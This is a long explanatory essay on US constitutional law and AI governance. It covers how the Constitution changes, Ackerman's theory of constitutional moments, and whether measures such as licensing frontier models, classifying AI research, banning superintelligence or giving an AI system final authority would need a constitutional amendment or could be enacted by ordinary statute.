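# Could Governing Superintelligence Require a Constitutional Moment, and What Would Make It Legitimate?

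## How the American Constitution changes, and why advanced AI raises the question

The United States Constitution, written in 1787, sets up the federal government and limits what it may do. It is the country's supreme law, so courts refuse to enforce ordinary laws that conflict with it. Passing an ordinary law takes a majority in each house of Congress and, usually, the president's signature. Changing the Constitution takes much more, and lawyers disagree about whether the written procedure is the only way it has ever changed. The disagreement bears on artificial intelligence because some rules for very powerful AI systems might go beyond what the Constitution now allows, or might be too important to leave to ordinary laws, which the next Congress can repeal.

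### The written procedure

Article V, the Constitution's amendment procedure, normally works in two steps. Two thirds of the House and two thirds of the Senate propose an amendment, and then three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, ratify it. The president has no role, and Congress does not send its proposal to the White House for approval, according to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*. Article V also lets two thirds of the state legislatures demand a convention to propose amendments, but nobody has ever completed this route.

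Congress has proposed 33 amendments since the founding and the states have ratified 27, according to the official commentary on the text, the Constitution Annotated's *Article V* (2022). Far more proposals never get through Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Measures Proposed to Amend the Constitution* lists approximately 11,985 attempts up to January 3, 2025, or about 440 for every amendment ratified, and the Pew Research Center's *Lawmakers frequently sponsor amendments to the U.S. Constitution* (2026) counts another 67 in the current Congress by July 21, 2026. That ratio exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, since members can easily introduce amendments that have no prospects. Still, the last amendment that Congress proposed and the states ratified in the same era gave eighteen-year-olds the vote in 1971. Congress proposed the only later one, on congressional pay, in 1789, and the states did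 not finish ratifying it until 1992.

The framers meant amendment to be hard, but not as hard as it is today. Their first charter, the Articles of Confederation, let any state veto a change, and attempts to fix even its obvious defects failed. James Madison defended Article V as a middle course between a constitution too easy to change and one too difficult. Thirteen states can now block any amendment, and because they can be the thirteen smallest, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2007), in *The Living Constitution*, wrote of a veto held by five percent of the population.

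### The puzzle of the 1930s

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, such as the power to regulate commerce among the states. In the early twentieth century the Supreme Court read these powers narrowly and protected freedom of contract, so it struck down laws on minimum wages and maximum hours. When President Franklin Roosevelt answered the Great Depression with the New Deal, a large programme of economic regulation and social insurance, the Court at first struck down parts of that too. In 1937 it changed direction. The result was practically unlimited federal power over the economy, a presidency with broad authority to make rules, and federal law on wages, pensions and labour unions.

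No amendment granted any of this. If anything, the amendments of the period point the other way. The Twenty-First ended the national ban on alcohol in 1933, and the Twenty-Second, after Roosevelt's four election victories, limited presidents to two terms. Ackerman imagines a foreign jurist who knows the text of the American Constitution but none of its history. After reading those two amendments, the jurist concludes with complete confidence that the New Deal must have been a revolt against big government.

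Ackerman argues that American democracy runs on two tracks. On the first, which he calls normal politics, elected officials make everyday decisions. Winning an election entitles them to do this, but not to overturn fundamental decisions that the people themselves made earlier. That requires the second track, higher lawmaking, in which a movement has to persuade an unusual number of citizens to treat its proposal as a fundamental question, give opponents a fair chance to organise, and then keep winning as the argument goes on. A constitutional moment is a period, often a decade or more, in which a movement succeeds in doing this. Courts then protect the result against later officials who have won only ordinary elections.

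*New Deals*, The New Republic's review of Ackerman's first volume, describes the pattern he sees in constitutional change. One branch of government signals a dramatic change, another resists, and voters settle the conflict over several years, as Ackerman believes they did in Roosevelt's favor in 1936 and afterwards. He finds three such periods: the founding, the years after the Civil War, and the New Deal. He argues that all three broke the existing rules for changing the Constitution. After the Civil War, for example, Congress refused to seat the Southern states' representatives until enough of those states had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws.

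Ackerman thinks Americans go around the amendment procedure in Article V because it suited people who saw themselves first as New Yorkers or Georgians, while Americans now see themselves first as Americans. Their big decisions therefore appear in national texts. Some are landmark statutes, ordinary laws that people come to treat as almost constitutional, such as the Social Security Act of 1935. Others are superprecedents, court decisions that are practically beyond overruling, such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racially segregated schools.

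Three other explanations compete with his. The traditional one is rediscovery, in which the Court corrected a mistake after 1937 by returning to the broad national powers that the founding generation had recognised. The second is adaptation, in which judges apply the same words case by case to a changed economy, where a strike at one Pennsylvania steel company has effects across the country. The third is that the change was unlawful and much of modern federal government lacks a constitutional basis.

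The New Republic's reviewer prefers adaptation, arguing that because the American Constitution is a written text, an unwritten amendment is not an amendment. I think this dispute matters to more than historians. If either rediscovery or adaptation is the right account, the New Deal did not change the Constitution outside Article V, so it can't serve as a precedent for doing so to govern AI.

The explanations also differ on how easily the changes can be reversed. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin accepts that the great statutes and rulings of the twentieth century matter enormously, but classes them as "constructions", meaning patterns of practice built on the older text. In a reply to critics, *For the Symposium on Bruce Ackerman, We The People, Volume Three*, Ackerman (2014) objects that five hostile justices could then dismantle them, whereas only the people can undo a change that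 the people themselves made.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

Whether a rule became part of the Constitution is one matter, and whether anyone ought to obey it is another. The word "legitimate" tends to blur them. The Harvard law professor Richard Fallon (2020), in *Author's Response*, separates three senses:

- Legal legitimacy depends mostly on the law's own criteria. A rule has it if the right bodies made it in the right way.
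- Sociological legitimacy is a fact about public opinion. A regime has it if people believe that it deserves respect and perhaps obedience, whether or not they are correct.
- Moral legitimacy means actually deserving that respect. A morally legitimate decision typically has a claim to obedience even from those who think it mistaken.

Fallon's example is the Nazi regime, which may have had considerable sociological legitimacy in 1930s Germany but had no moral legitimacy.

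Moral legitimacy in this sense is a less demanding standard than justice. No constitutional order has been perfectly just, and Fallon wants a standard that real governments can meet. A citizen could therefore think a legitimate limit on AI development too strict, or far too weak, and still have a duty to obey it. Fallon names democratic decision, just content and fair procedure as possible sources of legitimacy.

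The three kinds can also contribute to one another, and the American founding is an awkward example. Under the Articles of Confederation, a single state could block an amendment. The framers nevertheless wrote that their new Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and they put the decision to special state conventions instead of the legislatures. North Carolina and Rhode Island at first refused, and George Washington took office without them. This was doubtful at best under the rules then in force, but Fallon (2005) argues in *Legitimacy and the Constitution* that the Constitution's legal standing now depends more on present acceptance than on how the states ratified it. His argument draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's theory that law ultimately rests on what judges and other officials accept as law. Parliament's commands likewise stopped being law in the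 American colonies when officials there no longer accepted them as law.

Ackerman's theory depends on something like this, because his constitutional moments begin outside the rules and end up as law. But people can accept a regime out of fear, habit or exhaustion as well as conviction, so a regime that everyone has stopped resisting may have become legal without becoming any more deserving of acceptance.

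### What superintelligence could change

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, though since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Superintelligence in the first sense raises a constitutional question because constitutions distribute power, and it could redistribute that power without any change to the text.

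A government today depends on very large numbers of citizens to carry out its orders, staff its army and pay its taxes. They can refuse, leak, strike or stall, which protects liberty in ways the Constitution doesn't mention. If AI systems did most of that work, whoever controlled those systems would need much less cooperation from everybody else. Citizens would keep their votes and legal rights but have less power to defend them. This forecast could be wrong, because AI that made human workers more productive might raise their bargaining power. The outcome probably depends on how many jobs machines take over entirely.

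The second problem is that most of the Constitution's limits bind only governments, so a private company that silences or spies on people does not normally violate the Bill of Rights. That arrangement looks reasonable while the state is far stronger than any company, but less so if a handful of companies own systems that can outthink the agencies that supervise them.

The obvious remedy is federal control, through licences for developers, laboratory inspections, orders to halt the training of dangerous models, and perhaps public ownership. Each of these adds to the power of the state, which is the third problem. The New Deal raised a similar worry when the federal government took charge of private economic power. But regulating steelmakers never gave a president the means to do without civil servants, and controlling a superintelligent system might. A regime that solved the problem of company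 power could therefore worsen the problem of state power over citizens.

Existing law may still be adequate. Since 1937 Congress has had broad power to regulate the national economy, and that power may easily cover a licensing law for AI developers. The case for constitutional change is strongest where a rule would restructure the branches of government, restrict basic rights, or need to last even when Congress opposes it.

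### Strict and loose uses of "constitutional moment"

People who write about AI also use the phrase "constitutional moment", but they usually mean something broader than Ackerman does. *AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI forces humanity to "renegotiate the fundamental structures that underpin society". Those structures need not be legal ones, and the renegotiation need not involve an election. The political theorist Danielle Allen's work on AI and democratic renewal is also closer to this broad idea than to Ackerman's.

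In the loose sense, a constitutional moment is a situation that calls for deep change. Ackerman uses the term for a process by which voters have already made such a change, and he sets demanding conditions for it. When a critic suggested that his theory would let a president claim a mandate from a single burst of popular acclaim, Ackerman replied in 2014 by pointing to the civil rights era. That process ran from *Brown* in 1954 through the elections of 1964 and 1968 to the Nixon administration's defeat of Southern resistance to school desegregation by the autumn of 1970.

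The same reply compares two measures from that period. The Twenty-Fourth Amendment, which banned poll taxes in federal elections, was ratified under Article V in 1964, but most of the public paid little attention. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 was an ordinary statute, but it followed a landslide election and police violence against marchers at Selma, Alabama, and 70 million viewers watched President Lyndon Johnson propose it. Ackerman thinks the statute has the better claim to be a decision of the people. Someone who cares mainly about legal certainty will answer that everyone can at least agree on what the amendment is.

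The two senses are easily and dangerously confused. AI may well call for new basic rules, but that need alone does not give any particular government the people's authority to write them. Timing makes that authority harder to obtain, because Ackerman's process takes years of argument and repeated elections, while AI capabilities can change greatly between one election and the next.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "constitution" in a third sense, unrelated to the other two, for the document describing how Claude should think and behave. The company writes that document, trains the model on it and can revise it without asking voters, and courts do not treat it as higher law. It may still affect who holds power, since it shapes what a widely used system will help people do, so a constitutional rule for AI might one day have to cover it.

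## Deciding whether an AI rule needs constitutional change

Congress could enact most proposals for controlling advanced AI as ordinary laws. Courts would strike down a few no matter how carefully Congress drafted them, and only those need constitutional change. Three questions separate the two groups.

The first question is which power Congress would use to make the rule. For AI, it would nearly always be the power over commerce among the states. The second question is which constitutional limit the rule runs into. Some limits protect people, such as the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's requirements that the government pay for property it takes and follow fair procedures, known as due process. Others concern who may make a government decision and who may dismiss that person. The last question is whether Congress could redraft the rule to respect the limit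 and still get what it wanted.

An AI rule is labeled "statute" if current doctrine lets Congress enact it by ordinary law, and "doubtful" if the precedents conflict or don't address the question. It is labeled "amendment" if the Constitution forbids the rule's purpose, so that any version a court would uphold could not achieve it. "Amendment" covers constitutional change by any route, including Ackerman's constitutional moments, because the choice of route is a separate problem. These labels are predictions of what courts would do in late 2026, and a rule that Congress could enact by statute may still be a bad idea.

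| Measure | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing the training of frontier models | Statute | Congress can regulate the industry, and fair procedures meet the free-speech objection |
| Classifying AI research | Doubtful | Courts presume that bans on publication are unconstitutional |
| Banning superintelligence | Statute | Congress can ban a product, if the ban covers building it and not writing about it |
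| Compulsory public ownership of a laboratory | Statute | The government may take private property if it pays |
| An AI agency whose heads the president cannot dismiss | Amendment | The Supreme Court ruled out this protection in June 2026 |
| A binding veto for an international body | Doubtful | No American official would control the decision |
| Final governmental authority for an AI system | Amendment | The Constitution gives that authority to elected and appointed people |

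### Licensing frontier training

A licensing law would bar companies from training or releasing frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, until a regulator had approved them. Aircraft, new drugs and nuclear reactors already need such approval.

Congress can regulate large AI developers under its power over interstate commerce. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let it regulate even wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, because many such farmers together affect the national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied the same reasoning to home-grown marijuana. The Cato Institute's *Ream v. U.S. Department of Treasury* attacks both rulings, arguing that the commerce power originally covered only trade and transport across state lines. Large AI developers would struggle to escape even that narrower rule, because they buy imported chips, rent data centres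 in several states and sell to customers everywhere.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined the main legal objections to licensing and classification and concluded that a licensing law would probably survive. Alex Mark, a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did the legal analysis, supervised by Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. On its project page (Mark, 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*), MIRI cautions that the topic is outside that team's expertise and calls the analysis "a starting point for future work".

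Its free-speech argument distinguishes a model's training algorithms from its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in code that other engineers read and discuss, so the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms. It probably doesn't protect the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, because they instruct a machine and carry no message between people. The closest precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a cryptographer who wanted to publish his encryption code persuaded the courts that it was a form of academic expression. That ruling isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

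Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment applies. A licence would then be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, but of the milder, administrative kind. Courts accept this kind if the law sets clear standards, the agency decides promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government has to justify any refusal.

Safety tests are harder to defend when they check what a model writes, for example whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon, because rules aimed at the content of speech must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either planned an imminent attack on the United States. A regulator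 could similarly argue that it need not wait for an AI-assisted attack. They concede that some judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

Only Congress can create such a regime. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Mark and Scher found no agency with clear authority over frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act exists to secure supplies for national defence, so it is a poor basis for restricting a product.

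The latest ruling reinforces that conclusion, though it weakens the doctrine behind it. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports does not let him impose tariffs. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine and declared that it has no exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to reach the same result. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". Even so, a president who tried to license AI developers under a few vague words in an old statute would have to persuade both groups of justices.

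Congress may not give away its power to legislate, but it can leave technical details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund for telephone and internet service under a New Deal law, the Communications Act of 1934. The Supreme Court majority rejected the challengers' call for a stricter test, partly because, as the Yale Journal on Regulation reports, such a test "would throw a host of federal statutes into doubt". Congress could therefore direct an AI agency to prevent specified catastrophic harms and let the agency decide which models to examine and how.

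Slow rulemaking is probably a bigger obstacle to AI rules than constitutional law. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 180 days in public comment and another 90 days in review before it takes effect. If the agency wants standard information from ten or more developers, it must also go through the Paperwork Reduction Act process. By Mark and Scher's schedule, that process takes 208 days before the budget office begins its own 60-day review. Model capabilities could change several times in that period. Mark and Scher propose that Congress exempt the AI agency from these steps, which an ordinary law can do.

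Due process also requires the government to treat developers fairly. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first giving him a hearing on whether he might be at fault. An AI company with a licence could expect a similar hearing, although courts have long let officials act before a hearing in emergencies, such as by seizing diseased food. Mark and Scher also recommend licences that expire, so that no developer acquires a permanent entitlement. Congress can do all of this by statute.

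### Classifying AI research

Classification would forbid people to publish certain AI research. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, a rule lawyers call "born secret". It covers universities and private researchers who have never worked for the government.

The First Amendment limits orders against publication much more strictly than it limits licences. Such an order is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

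Only one court has applied that standard to a born secret. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision. It is therefore weak precedent, and it concerned a weapon whose effects nobody disputed. In September 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that predictions about AI would meet the same standard.

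Stronger evidence of harm could change this, and the research topic probably matters too. A method for removing a model's safeguards against weapons design is more like bomb plans than a paper on cheaper training is. Enforcement would still be awkward, because prosecutors may have to reveal a secret in open court to prove that someone leaked it.

A statute that classified only the AI research the government performs or pays for would be constitutionally safer, because the government can demand secrecy from its own employees and contractors. But private companies do much of the sensitive work with their own money, so such a statute would achieve little. Extending it to that work would be constitutionally doubtful.

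### Banning superintelligence

Opponents of alcohol amended the Constitution in 1919 to ban it. Congress banned marijuana in 1970 with an ordinary statute, and the Supreme Court upheld that ban in *Raich* even for plants grown at home. A statute was enough in 1970 largely because of the New Deal settlement, the post-1937 position that Congress may regulate the national economy broadly. If Congress can forbid a plant that people grow and use at home, it can very probably forbid an industrial product that takes enormous data centres to build.

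Free speech law limits how Congress could write the ban. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI development, a complete moratorium comes close to a classic prior restraint, a problem that licensing avoids. Congress would do best to prohibit the conduct of training or running a system beyond a defined level of capability. Judges have repeatedly upheld rules that target what software does, including restrictions on code for making untraceable guns and a requirement that sellers of stock-advice programs register. A ban that also covered papers and lectures about superintelligence would meet the same objections as classification.

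Due process requires a criminal law to define what it bans clearly enough for people to follow, and courts could refuse to enforce one that is too vague. A general description of superintelligence conveys the danger, but a company couldn't use it to check whether a planned training run is legal. The law would need a measurable threshold, such as computing power or scores on specified tests, though each of these is an imperfect proxy for superintelligence.

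Developers would also claim compensation for money they had spent on forbidden projects. Mark and Scher leave that question open, but precedent favours the government. After Kansas introduced prohibition in the 1880s, the Supreme Court held that a brewer whose property lost most of its value was not owed compensation, because the state had prohibited a harmful use and had not taken the brewery for itself. Congress could enact the ban by statute, though a later Congress could repeal it.

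### Taking a laboratory into public ownership

The constitutional rule for buying out an AI company against its owners' will is simpler than the rule for licensing one. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Courts interpret "public use" broadly, and national security would almost certainly qualify.

Congress would have to authorise the purchase. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back because no law had given him that power. Congress would also have to find the money, which is a serious obstacle but not a constitutional one. Compensation normally means market value, and investors value a leading laboratory by the profits they expect from it over decades.

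The government could acquire the weights, computers and trade secrets, but it could not make the staff stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour.

Congress can nationalise an AI laboratory by statute. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress created, counts as part of the government for First Amendment purposes. A nationalised laboratory would probably count too, so, unlike a private company, it could not refuse customers because of their politics. But nationalisation would also put a powerful system under officials who answer to the president.

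### An agency the president cannot control

Someone who worries about that concentration of power will want a regulator that can resist political pressure. For 91 years, Congress's standard way to build one was to put several commissioners in charge, give them fixed terms, and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this design for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after Roosevelt had fired a commissioner.

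In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump could dismiss two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because they did not fit his administration's priorities. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had let Congress protect such commissioners from dismissal at will. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him so that voters know whom to blame. Justice Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that the Constitution's text never mentions dismissal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

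The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* would clearly cover an AI licensing body. The Court said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the signs of this power: making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name. A regulator with none of these powers could only advise.

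The exception for central banking doesn't help much, because a new AI agency has no comparable history. On the same day, the justices voted 5–4 to uphold protection from dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains. They relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the national banks of the early republic.

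Congress still has weaker tools. It could require a quorum before the agency acts, or a supermajority vote that needs support from minority-party members. Either rule can slow or stop the agency, and the effect of a stoppage would depend on the default. If companies need a licence to train frontier models, a president who fires the commissioners also halts that training, whereas if companies may train unless the agency objects, the firings amount to deregulation. Careful drafting could recover some of the protection that Congress has lost. Giving the commissioners security in office would require an amendment, unless a later Court changes its mind.

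### A binding veto for an international body

Countries might agree that nobody will train a system above some threshold without permission from an international agency. The president can make such a treaty with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds, that Congress may pass laws to carry out a treaty even where it might otherwise lack the power. But a treaty can't override the Bill of Rights, so the free-speech limits would remain.

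The United States can bind itself under international law to follow another body's decisions, but those decisions do not automatically bind American courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice against Texas because neither the treaties nor any statute had made such judgments domestic law. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court refused to enforce later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, partly because it thought letting an international body make American law would raise constitutional problems.

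Congress could try to fix this by giving the agency's vetoes the force of law in advance, but that would run into the rules on delegation and executive control. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company helped to run the telephone fund, and the Court upheld the arrangement after finding that the federal commission had "retained all decision-making authority", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. The company only gave advice, whereas an international agency with a true veto would have decision-making power of its own. After *Slaughter*, critics would add that the president could not dismiss its officials.

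An international veto that took effect without any American decision is constitutionally doubtful at best. The practical solution is for the United States to promise to follow the international agency's objections but leave the final decision to American officials. Congress could order the domestic regulator to refuse a licence whenever the agency objects, and let the president or Congress override that rule in breach of the treaty. Courts would be more likely to accept this arrangement, but other governments might not regard it as a veto.

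### Final authority for an AI system

Suppose Congress decided that a superintelligent system would set interest rates, approve weapons or judge licence applications better than any official, and made the system's decisions final, so that no human officeholder could overrule it or switch it off. The constitutional rules for each branch of government would be an obstacle. Laws need votes in both houses. Federal judicial power belongs to judges who hold office during good behaviour. Executive power belongs to the president, and under *Slaughter* whoever exercises it must answer to him.

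Defenders of the idea could reply that Congress has long let mechanical tests trigger legal consequences, as when a statute raises a benefit by a formula or imposes a duty when some fact occurs. But legislators can work out what a formula will do before they vote on it. A system that weighs new circumstances and reaches conclusions nobody foresaw is exercising discretion, which the Constitution assigns to people whom others can remove or outvote. Anyone who lost a licence to the system could also claim a due process right to an impartial hearing, and the courts would have to decide whether a machine can provide one.

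Congress could pass a law requiring officials to consult an AI system, or letting it make initial decisions that a person can review. Officials might then approve whatever it recommends, because they trust it or can't follow its reasoning. Courts would not see a violation, because they ask who holds legal authority and rarely whose reasoning produced the decision. Giving an AI system final authority formally requires an amendment, but officials can defer to it in practice without any legal change. People who want humans to keep control may therefore need an amendment more than people who want to give control to AI.

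### How much depends on the New Deal settlement

Licensing, a ban and public ownership all rest on doctrines that the Court adopted or confirmed after 1937. Before then, it often treated manufacturing as a local matter beyond Congress's reach. In 1918 it struck down a federal law against interstate trade in the products of child labour, reasoning that Congress was really regulating production. By that logic, training a model inside a single data centre would look like manufacturing, and Congress might have had no power to license it. Developers could also have argued, as employers did against maximum-hours laws, that the rules violated their freedom of contract. Mark and Scher note that economic rules now need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. In 1935 the Court twice struck down parts of a New Deal law, the National Industrial Recovery Act, for delegating too much power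 to the president, but it has not struck down a federal statute on that ground since.

These foundations are under some pressure. In April 2026 two federal appeals courts disagreed about an 1868 ban on distilling spirits at home. The Fifth Circuit held that the taxing power did not authorize the ban, and eleven days later the Sixth Circuit upheld it. According to Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States*, the trial judge in the Fifth Circuit case had also rejected the commerce power. John Ream, the distiller who lost in the Sixth Circuit, asked the Supreme Court in his *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) to overrule or clarify *Raich*, and the State of Ohio (2026) and 14 other states backed him.

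Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* that in October the Court agreed to hear the Fifth Circuit case, which the Justice Department preferred. The ruling under review concerns taxation, so the justices can decide the case without addressing the commerce power. Justice Thomas still wants to narrow that power, according to Reason's *On Marijuana and Guns, Clarence Thomas Still Wants To Limit Federal Power* (2026). But in December 2025 a similar challenge to federal marijuana law did not get the four votes needed for a hearing, Marijuana Moment reported.

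A direct threat to AI licensing therefore looks remote. The large laboratories are so plainly part of interstate commerce that even a Court that overruled *Raich* might uphold rules for them. But Mark and Scher observe that better algorithms and hardware could move AI development out of large data centres. Someone who trained a dangerous model at home for private use would then have much the same argument as the home distiller. Congress can prepare for this by recording evidence of national effects and by covering only systems built with hardware that has crossed a state line. It has used this second limit in other laws since the Court struck down a law on guns near schools in 1995.

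*Slaughter* shows the risk of relying on an old precedent. Six justices discarded *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision on which Congress had built dozens of agencies, without a constitutional amendment. Ackerman could fairly answer that the 1935 decision was a defeat for Roosevelt and never part of what voters endorsed, but that answer would not protect a regulator's commissioners from being fired.

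For people who mainly want to control AI companies, protecting the settlement probably matters more than seeking a new constitutional moment. Congress already has most of the power it needs, and reopening the Constitution could leave it with less. People who fear a government armed with superintelligence have more reason to seek constitutional change, because the settlement does little to restrain a president who uses AI to avoid depending on citizens. Their strongest case is for amendments that limit the state.

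### The case for doing less

Some scholars would reject most of the seven measures before asking whether they were constitutional. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that new technology seldom needs new law of any kind. He describes a cycle, running from the printing press through comic books to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. In his view, the general law of injury, contract, property and crime already covers most of the harm, including fraud committed with a machine's help.

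Dickinson argues that special rules go wrong for several reasons. Regulators must guess how a technology will develop and can't gather the scattered knowledge they need. Established companies have the most at stake and the best lobbyists, so they shape the rules and keep out newcomers. Procedures then make bad rules slow to correct. Mark and Scher also complain that the procedures are slow, but they want Congress to exempt the AI regulator from them, whereas Dickinson would rather have judges decide cases one at a time.

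His argument applies even more strongly to amendments than to statutes, because a mistaken amendment is far harder to repeal. An amendment that defined superintelligence by today's measures of computing power could become useless within a few years but remain in force for decades.

The weak point is the assumption that the law can wait for harm. A court can compensate someone defamed by a chatbot, but it can't do much after a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible or kills the people who would have sued. Mark and Scher stress that regulation has usually followed catastrophe, as when a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration, and they think there might be no second attempt with a superintelligent system. Dickinson's examples, from novels to video games, come from technologies whose worst failures society survived.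 How far his history applies depends on whether society would also survive the failures of superintelligence, which can't be determined from the history.

His approach also offers little help with the problems that need an amendment, because no lawsuit for injury or breach of contract will make a regulator independent of the president or ensure that human officials make the final decisions. But he allows for legal change that is "rare, modest, and general", and a short constitutional rule reserving final government decisions to accountable people could fit that description better than a detailed licensing code.

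## Choosing between an amendment, a statute, emergency powers and a constitutional moment

Anyone judging a proposed AI regime has to ask how its supporters mean to adopt it, because a rule that needs an amendment may have no realistic chance of getting one, and even a statute may pass too late to help. Congress and the states can amend the Constitution under Article V, or Congress can pass a statute. The president can declare an emergency and use powers that Congress granted earlier. A political movement can also attempt what Ackerman calls a constitutional moment.

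| Route | Who must agree | How long it has taken | What it can change | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Two thirds of each house, then 38 states | 100 days to 202 years | Anything except a state's equal vote in the Senate | Another amendment |
| Statute | A majority of each house and the president; usually 60 senators in practice | About a year for the Atomic Energy Act | Whatever the Constitution already lets Congress do | Another statute |
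| Emergency powers | The president | A day | Only what earlier statutes allow | The president lets them lapse, or two thirds of each house override a veto |
| Constitutional moment | Voters over several elections, then the courts | A decade or two | In Ackerman's view, the Constitution's meaning | In Ackerman's view, another such movement |

Nobody can enact a constitutional moment the way Congress enacts a law. A movement can pass statutes and win elections on them, but it learns only years later whether courts treat the result as fundamental. Supporters of an AI rule will therefore usually start with an amendment, a statute or emergency powers, even if they hope to follow Ackerman's process eventually.

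### The arithmetic of Article V

If every member votes, an amendment needs 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. Then 38 states have to ratify it, through their legislatures or, if Congress prefers, through specially elected conventions. Opponents can stop it with 146 representatives, 34 senators or 13 states. To block it in a state legislature, they need to win only one chamber, and every state except Nebraska has two. Each major party usually controls a chamber in more than 13 states, so an amendment that either party opposes as a bloc will fail.

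Ackerman rounded his five percent up from his own count of about 4.5 percent for the thirteen smallest states in 2007. That share has hardly changed. By the Census Bureau's estimates for July 2025, which the construction trade association AGC republishes, those states have 15.07 million of the country's 341.8 million people, or 4.4 percent. If half the residents of each state were enough to defeat an amendment there, 2.2 percent of Americans could block it.

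In the worst case, the thirteen smallest states, from Wyoming and Vermont up to Nebraska, could block an amendment, though they seldom agree on anything controversial. The thirteen largest states, which could also block one, hold 62 percent of the population. The failure of an AI amendment would therefore be little evidence of whether most Americans wanted it. The 38 smallest states, with only 40 percent of the population, could ratify an amendment that the twelve largest opposed, but the House makes that unlikely because its seats are distributed by population.

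Article V looks better for rules that limit the president. He can veto a statute, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house, the same 290 and 67 votes that an amendment needs. He can't veto an amendment. So if he opposed a rule against using AI to replace officials who might refuse his orders, passing it as an amendment would take no more votes in Congress than passing it as a statute. The states would still have to ratify the amendment, but the next Congress couldn't repeal it.

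### Fast, slow and failed amendments

The Twenty-Sixth Amendment, on the voting age, was ratified faster than any other. In 1970 Congress passed a statute letting eighteen-year-olds vote in all elections. That December the Supreme Court held that Congress could set the age for federal elections but not for state ones, which left many states to pay for two sets of voter rolls. Congress proposed the amendment in March 1971, and the states ratified it 100 days later. The amendment was short, most politicians already agreed with it, and doing nothing would have cost the states money.

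An AI amendment could conceivably follow the same path. Congress might pass a statute requiring a human official to make certain decisions, a court might strike down part of it, and the states might then quickly ratify an amendment restoring that part. Ratification that quick depends on agreement that already exists. An amendment protecting a regulator's independence from the president would be much harder to ratify, because that issue divides the parties more.

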